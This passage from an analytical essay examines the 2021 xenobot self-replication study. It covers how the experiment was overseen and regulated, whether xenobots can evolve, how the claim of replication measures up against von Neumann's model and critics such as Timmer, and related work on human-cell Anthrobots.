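The paper lists one approval, although the University of Vermont's phrase about federal, state and institutional ethics experts suggests that several bodies had examined the dangers of self-replication. Tufts University's animal care and use committee and its department of laboratory animal medicine had approved "all animal use" under a numbered protocol. Such a committee mainly checks that researchers treat animals properly, in this case the frogs and their embryos, rather than whether a new kind of organism might spread.

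Blackiston told Benjamin in an interview that work with living cells is subject to institutional, state and federal oversight, including rules on the use and disposal of tissue. He told EMBS that review boards with members from the wider community had provided oversight before the experiments began. US rules require an animal committee to have at least one member from outside the institution, so he may have meant that committee. When Ira Flatow asked on Science Friday what would happen if xenobots got into a pond, Bongard mentioned animal welfare rules and laboratory safety before saying that xenobots need loose cells to replicate, which is the only one of these points that explains why the pond would be safe.

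The word "vetted" implied more scrutiny than the paper reports, though this does not mean that the approvals were inadequate for an experiment with so little risk. Biosafety committees at US laboratories mainly have to review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and these xenobots had ordinary frog DNA. The team offered the absence of genetic modification as a reassurance, but it also removed one of the usual reasons for a safety review.

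### Later versions

On 9 December, two University of Melbourne researchers discussed the gap in regulation in *Will self-replicating 'xenobots' cure diseases, yield new bioweapons* (Coghlan and Leins, 2021). They did not think the existing xenobots were too dangerous to study, but they were concerned about what might follow, including xenobots made from human embryos or stem cells. International treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, already ban any hostile use. The rules outside warfare are less clear, and no single regulator is clearly responsible for work that combines biology, robotics and AI. Coghlan and Leins suggested as a model a 2017 report by the US national academies, which set out the conditions under which scientists might make heritable changes to human genes.

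They also warned that living matter can behave in unforeseen ways, and that organisms introduced by people can damage ecosystems unintentionally. Introduced organisms have often done such damage. The xenobots lend some support to the first warning, since they were said to be unable to reproduce and were found to replicate within a year, although the team had been looking for this. But Coghlan and Leins overstated the result when they wrote that it brings scientists closer to organisms that replicate indefinitely. The experiment produced four shrinking generations, with people supplying the cells each time, which is not much of a step in that direction.

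Regulators still face similar questions about other new forms of life. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) looked for gaps in the oversight of synthetic cells by applying existing biosafety and biosecurity policies to new capabilities. Xenobots differ because they are made of natural cells, but the same exercise would be useful before anyone released one into a river.

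A more theoretical warning appeared on the Genetic Literacy Project's website, in an excerpt from an article about the replication paper. According to the article, "Darwinian systems are inherently dangerous" because they are difficult to control even in the best circumstances. It recommends biological machines that do one job and then expire.

The 2021 xenobots do not evolve, so this advice does not apply to them, though it is sensible for anything that does. The only evolution in the project took place in the computer. Evolution by natural selection needs variations that parents pass on to their offspring. A xenobot's offspring get their genes from the embryos that supplied the loose cells, so a mutation in the parent cannot reach them. They do not inherit its shape either. Blackiston told Benjamin that "nothing is passed from one generation to the next", and Levin agreed in Grow by Ginkgo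 that xenobots lack strong heredity. Kritz was therefore mistaken to assume that xenobots could adapt to new food, and Nautilus was wrong to write under its headline that they can "replicate and evolve".

### Why study replication at all?

Bongard replied to the critics that society needs to understand replication. In the University of Vermont's release, he said that xenobots did not keep him awake at night, but that the next pandemic, pollution and climate change were real risks. He said there was a "moral imperative" to learn how to control, direct, suppress and amplify self-replication, and called xenobots an ideal system for doing so. On Science Friday he added that people would like to slow the spread of COVID and speed up the spread of vaccines, but are not very good at either.

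He is surely right that a pandemic is the greater danger, but that only ranks the two risks, and critics such as Coghlan and Leins were asking about later xenobots. His claim about learning is harder to accept. A virus spreads by entering cells and making them produce more viruses, and its progress depends on contact between people, immunity and mutation. None of this applies to xenobots. An experiment on how balls of frog skin push cells together might improve the design of other self-copying machines, but it is hard to see what epidemiologists would learn from it. Levin's case for the benefits does not depend on the comparison. He told EMBS that any assessment of risk should also count the suffering that better regenerative medicine could prevent, and xenobots are at least a direct way to study what determines the structures that groups of cells build.

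Kriegman and colleagues end the paper with a similar hope, that kinematic self-replication might allow people to deploy a small amount of biotechnology that quickly becomes more useful but is "designed to be maximally controllable". For this phrase they cite *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, *Nature*, 2011), a mathematical study of how many points in a network someone must steer to steer the whole network. It does not cover xenobots or the containment of living things. "Maximally controllable" is therefore a goal for future designs. The team's control in 2021 was much simpler, since the xenobots stopped replicating when the experimenters stopped adding loose cells.

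## Are they robots, and do they replicate? The dispute since 2021

John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, objected to the language of the replication paper soon after it came out. Mind Matters' *Is the Age of the Living, Self-Replicating Robot at Hand?* (2021) quoted his headline, "Interesting research, but no, we don't have living, reproducing robots". According to Pioneer Works, Timmer denied that xenobots replicate, because they do not make true copies of themselves. He thought the team had found a good way to get moving clusters of cells to organise other cells into smaller clusters, and that its loose use of words was partly to blame for the exaggerated headlines.

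The experiment's results support his factual claims. The offspring were smaller than their parents, the process stopped after four generations at most, and people supplied the cells. Whether this rules out "self-replication" depends on the definition of the term.

### Von Neumann's machine

Bongard defended the word by citing John von Neumann. He told Grow by Ginkgo that von Neumann had expected machines to copy themselves by finding raw materials and combining them through motion, not by growing and splitting. Von Neumann did start from what *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) calls "kinetic models", in which particles move and interact in continuous space.

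Von Neumann's machine has four parts. A constructor builds whatever a description specifies, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller makes the two work in the right order. The fourth part is a blueprint that describes the other three. When the machine replicates, the constructor follows the blueprint to build a new constructor, copier and controller from loose components. The copier then duplicates the blueprint, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine.

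The blueprint therefore serves as both instructions to follow and an object to copy. This avoids an endless regress, in which a blueprint that described itself would also need to describe that description. It also makes evolution possible, because if the blueprint acquires an error, the constructor builds a slightly different machine and the copier passes the error on. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, credit von Neumann with showing that open-ended construction needs a description separate from the machinery that interprets it.

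Kriegman and colleagues acknowledged in the 2021 paper that nothing in a xenobot's anatomy or genes clearly corresponds to these four parts. Each cell contains frog DNA but no instruction to gather loose cells into piles. Bongard saw this as a strength. In *Biological Robots*, a 2023 essay by the four xenobot researchers in *Soft Robotics*, he wrote that "the shape is the tape", meaning that a xenobot's body does the job of stored instructions. Shape does affect how well a xenobot gathers cells. But xenobots do not copy their shape as von Neumann's machine copies its instructions, since C-shaped xenobots had round offspring.

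### Four tests

Von Neumann described one way to build a replicator, but simpler things might replicate without his four parts. A looser standard would be based on whether the copy resembles its parent, whether offspring inherit variations, whether the parent assembles the copy, and whether the cycle can run without human handling.

The offspring of round xenobots resemble their parents fairly well, since they are also round, have cilia and swim. The offspring of C-shaped xenobots resemble their parents poorly, and Grow by Ginkgo was wrong to write that xenobots assemble "identical copies". Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard for their Columbia robots. Parent and offspring must have the same number of modules, connected in the same pattern. Most animals would struggle to meet that standard, and no xenobot could, since a parent has about 3,000 cells and a pile of 50 cells can become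 a swimming offspring.

Timmer's complaint about smaller clusters is more serious than it first appears. A copy can be smaller than its parent, as a newborn is, but xenobots don't grow up as newborns do, so the losses in size add up from one generation to the next.

Xenobots do not meet the criterion of inheritance, because parents pass on neither their genes nor their shape. The lack of genetic inheritance is one reason the team prefers "replicate" to "reproduce", according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days.

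Size is the one trait that a xenobot might conceivably pass on, if larger parents push together larger piles. The experiment can't show whether individual parents do this, because 12 of them share a dish and nobody can tell which built which offspring. The question may have no answer even in principle. In one simulated run, two ring-shaped xenobots together built a single offspring, and six C-shaped ones later built three, so it is the group that replicates, if anything does.

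Kriegman and colleagues pointed to amyloids as a possible molecular precedent. Amyloids are clumps of protein that grow as loose protein pieces join them. According to one hypothesis, they were the first things on Earth to replicate, before RNA, which replicates by serving as a template for its copy. The researchers write that amyloid seeds yield larger or smaller "offspring" depending on the supply of pieces and the physical conditions. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind diseases such as mad cow disease, also form clumps of various sizes.

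Xenobots resemble prions in that both gather ready-made material and produce offspring of variable size, but prions also have a kind of heredity that xenobots lack. A prion makes other proteins adopt its own misfolded shape, and different strains can keep their differences as they spread. A xenobot has no such effect on the cells it collects, which would form the same kind of ball if a person had pushed them together. The team said that xenobots are not a model for the origin of life, but hoped that they might shed light on the conditions it needed.

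Xenobots do part of the work of assembling their offspring. No offspring formed in dishes without xenobots, so the stickiness of the cells was not enough. Once the cells are in a pile, they tighten into a ball and grow cilia by themselves. Levin responds in *Biological Robots* that human engineers make the first xenobots in the same way, by bringing cells together and letting them do the rest. This is a fair reply to the objection that the parents do too little, but it also means that "building" overstates what either the engineers or the parents do. The Columbia robots also start with sophisticated parts, since every module already has motors and a computer.

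The cycle cannot yet run without human handling. Nobody touches the dish while the xenobots push cells together, but people have to sort the offspring and supply new cells between rounds. Blackiston called the process "fragile" and wrote that the investigator has to adjust several conditions carefully. Bacteria in a laboratory also need supplies, in their case broth, but they reproduce without anyone sorting them.

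"Kinematic self-replication" is therefore a reasonable name for what spherical xenobots do in a single round, because it means only that they assemble copies by moving material. "Self-replicating" alone suggests a process that keeps itself going, and this one did not. Timmer went too far if he meant there was no replication in any sense, but he was right about the headlines. The Discovery Institute's Mind Matters had a worse argument. It dismissed the result partly because stem cells naturally reproduce themselves, but the offspring formed because xenobots gathered cells that were already in the dish.

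Levin rejected inventing a new word. He told Grow by Ginkgo that Newton would have missed the point if he had used one word for what holds the moon and another for what pulls an apple, and he said of xenobots, "It really is replication." But Newton had one law that covered both the moon and the apple. Xenobots and bacteria both make more of themselves, yet so far no shared mechanism explains how, and xenobots lack heredity, which explains much about bacteria.

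### Animal caps under a new name

An older complaint from developmental biologists was that xenobots are ordinary animal caps with a more exciting name. Jamie Davies of the University of Edinburgh, who once wrote a review article with Levin, said in Scientific American's *Robots Made from Human Cells Can Move on Their Own* that most biologists who know these frog cells "could not really see what the fuss was about". Much of the criticism appeared on social media. Blackiston told Seven Days that the work had "enraged" some developmental biologists, partly because of terms such as "biological robots".

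Blackiston agreed with much of this in *Biological Robots*. He wrote that the simplest designs are spherical animal caps, that biologists have known for decades that such tissue moves, and that he would not claim to have discovered anything unexpected about it. He compared the cilia and muscle to wind-up toys, as Bongard had done on Science Friday. But he argued that the critics had overlooked the rest of the project, in which the team had combined skin with heart muscle, carved bodies into shapes that frogs never have, and used simulations to choose those shapes. He saw the use of living tissue as a building material as the advance.

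That is a good defence of the walking xenobots of 2020 and the C-shaped parents of 2021, but it does not cover the plain spheres, which replicated before the algorithm had designed anything. Spheres were the parents in five of the eight trials and the offspring in all eight. So animal caps, by Blackiston's own description, did most of the replicating in the paper.

The result is still new. Biologists knew that animal caps swim and that loose frog cells stick together, but Kriegman and colleagues wrote that nobody had seen any plant or animal replicate in this way, and none of these critics pointed to an earlier case. "Animal caps can gather loose cells into more animal caps" would have described the finding accurately and probably irritated embryologists less, but it would also have attracted far fewer reporters.

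### Four researchers, several vocabularies

The name "xenobot" was never official. Nerlich (2020) noticed that the first paper did not use it, and wondered whether an artifact can be an organism. Blackiston wrote that the team also left it out of the replication paper after feedback from other scientists. He avoids the word because it is not a technical term, and prefers "biomachine". He would use that term only when someone has designed the movement or put it to work, and would keep the old name for an unmodified animal cap.

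By this rule, the same ball of cells could be an animal cap in one dish and a biomachine in the next, depending on what the experimenter wanted from it, just as a stone becomes a paperweight when someone uses it as one. The label therefore describes what people are doing with the cells, and we can't use it to decide what the cells are.

Kriegman wrote that parts of animals are not robots, but become robots once people combine and shape them to produce desired behaviours. Claire Evans noted in Pioneer Works that this would make Frankenstein's monster a robot. The definition also seems to exclude the plain spheres, which nobody combined or shaped, although Kriegman calls xenobots in general "self-replicating" robots. Blackiston also thinks that robots are defined by design, along with autonomy and useful work, whatever their material. He told Dazed that the word "robot" comes from a century-old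 play by Karel Čapek, whose robots were artificial people made of flesh-like material, not metal.

The two biologists differ most about what the cells do by themselves. Levin wrote in *Biological Robots* that the "baseline behavior" of these skin cells, once free of the embryo, is to form a moving "proto-organism" capable of kinematic self-replication. In the same essay, Blackiston complained about articles claiming that the cells spontaneously generate new functions and behaviours. As the person who had built all the living designs, he said that the data do not support this. Yet the abstract of their 2021 paper says that replication "arises spontaneously". The experiment supports Levin in that nobody designed the spheres to replicate, but it also supports Blackiston, because they replicate only when someone has filled the dish with loose cells at a suitable density.

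Levin also treats replication as a sign of intelligence. He told Grow by Ginkgo that the team had taken away everything the cells would need to reproduce as frogs do, and that the cells had solved the problem in a new way within 48 hours. "If that's not intelligence, I don't know what is," he said. But xenobots had also pushed grains of iron oxide into piles, which were no use for replication. A simpler explanation is that xenobots pile up whatever is loose and frog cells happen to stick together. Kriegman wrote that xenobots sometimes appear to examine an object or decide to turn around, but that bundles of motors with no senses do the same when something tips them into a new position. Blackiston emailed Evans to ask her not to use words such as "think", "goal" or "intelligence".

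The ability to replicate is a poor test of whether something is an organism, and Levin does not go so far as to say that replication makes xenobots organisms. Blackiston, who does not consider them organisms by any definition, told Seven Days that a mule is sterile but still counts as an organism. Prions replicate, but hardly anyone calls them organisms.

### Balls of human cells that swim

Some scientists suspected that xenobots reflected something particular to frog cells rather than an ability of cells in general, because amphibians are unusually good at regrowing body parts. In *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023), Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues tested this with airway cells from adult humans. Levin was the senior author, and the team called the resulting biobots Anthrobots.

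Each Anthrobot started as a single cell in a gel, where it divided for two weeks and became a hollow ball with its cilia on the inside. The team then dissolved the gel and moved the balls to a dish that cells do not stick to. Within a week, cilia covered the outside and many of the balls were swimming. Of 2,281 balls, 1,127 moved at some point during the next three weeks. A drug that blocks cilia sharply reduced the movement, which confirmed that the cilia were driving it. Anthrobots measure between 0.03 and 0.5 millimetres across and live for 45 to 60 days.

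So neither frogs nor embryos are necessary for a self-moving ball of cells. The experiment did not test whether human cells can also replicate as the frog cells did. An Anthrobot grows from one cell by ordinary division, while a xenobot's offspring form when many loose cells clump together. Human airway cells may be able to clump together this way too, since two other groups had made similar ciliated balls by letting loose cells gather in small wells. An obvious next step would be to put Anthrobots among loose airway cells, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

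Those other groups called their balls organoids, meaning miniature organs or tissues grown to study health and disease. They were interested in the lung, and such studies generally kept the balls in gel, where they could not swim. Davies said that swimming is more or less inevitable once balls with beating cilia are free of the gel, and that he could not see why they "merit the term 'bots'". Levin's team replied that the movement is not just random. They sorted 30-second stretches of movement by how straight and how circular the paths were, and found four groups, which were related to the shape of the body and the arrangement of the cilia. This shows that the body affects the path, but the same is true of a paper plane, so it doesn't make the ball a robot.

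The blog post *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids* suggests that the main difference may be what the scientists intend. People make organoids to imitate an organ and biobots to do a job. This is close to Blackiston's rule for biomachines, and it explains why the argument has been so hard to settle with experiments, since measuring a ball of cells cannot reveal what its maker intended.

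### The 2021 result in recent papers

In May 2021, six months before the replication paper, the review *Artificial life* stated that xenobots could neither replicate nor evolve, and that calling them "living robots" was debatable. Xenobots still cannot evolve, and the name is still debatable.

Later papers mostly take replication for granted or leave it out. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as a demonstration of kinematic self-replication and don't object to the term. Their senior author, Hod Lipson, had published with Bongard years earlier, so their acceptance is not fully independent. *Wetware network-based AI* (Damiano, Fleres and colleagues, 2026) introduces xenobots as "synthetic organisms" and mentions their movement, collective action, regeneration and memory, but not replication. The 2025 review *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* calls a xenobot a robot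 made entirely of living cells and discusses its ability to heal.

Levin's own laboratory now describes the tissue more precisely and has moved closer to the embryologists' description, but it still uses the name "xenobots". Pai and colleagues say that their unsculpted xenobots come from animal caps, the embryologists' term for the tissue. They still list kinematic self-replication among the group behaviours of xenobots, and describe the unsculpted ones as closer to a proto-organism than to a typical organoid.

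Writing about agency in general, López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish between an ordinary artifact, which gets its purpose from a user, and an organism, whose parts work to keep the whole going. By this distinction, xenobots have something of both. Healing a wound helps to keep a xenobot's body going, but pushing cells into piles does nothing for the xenobot that does it, and so far only the experimenters have any use for the offspring.
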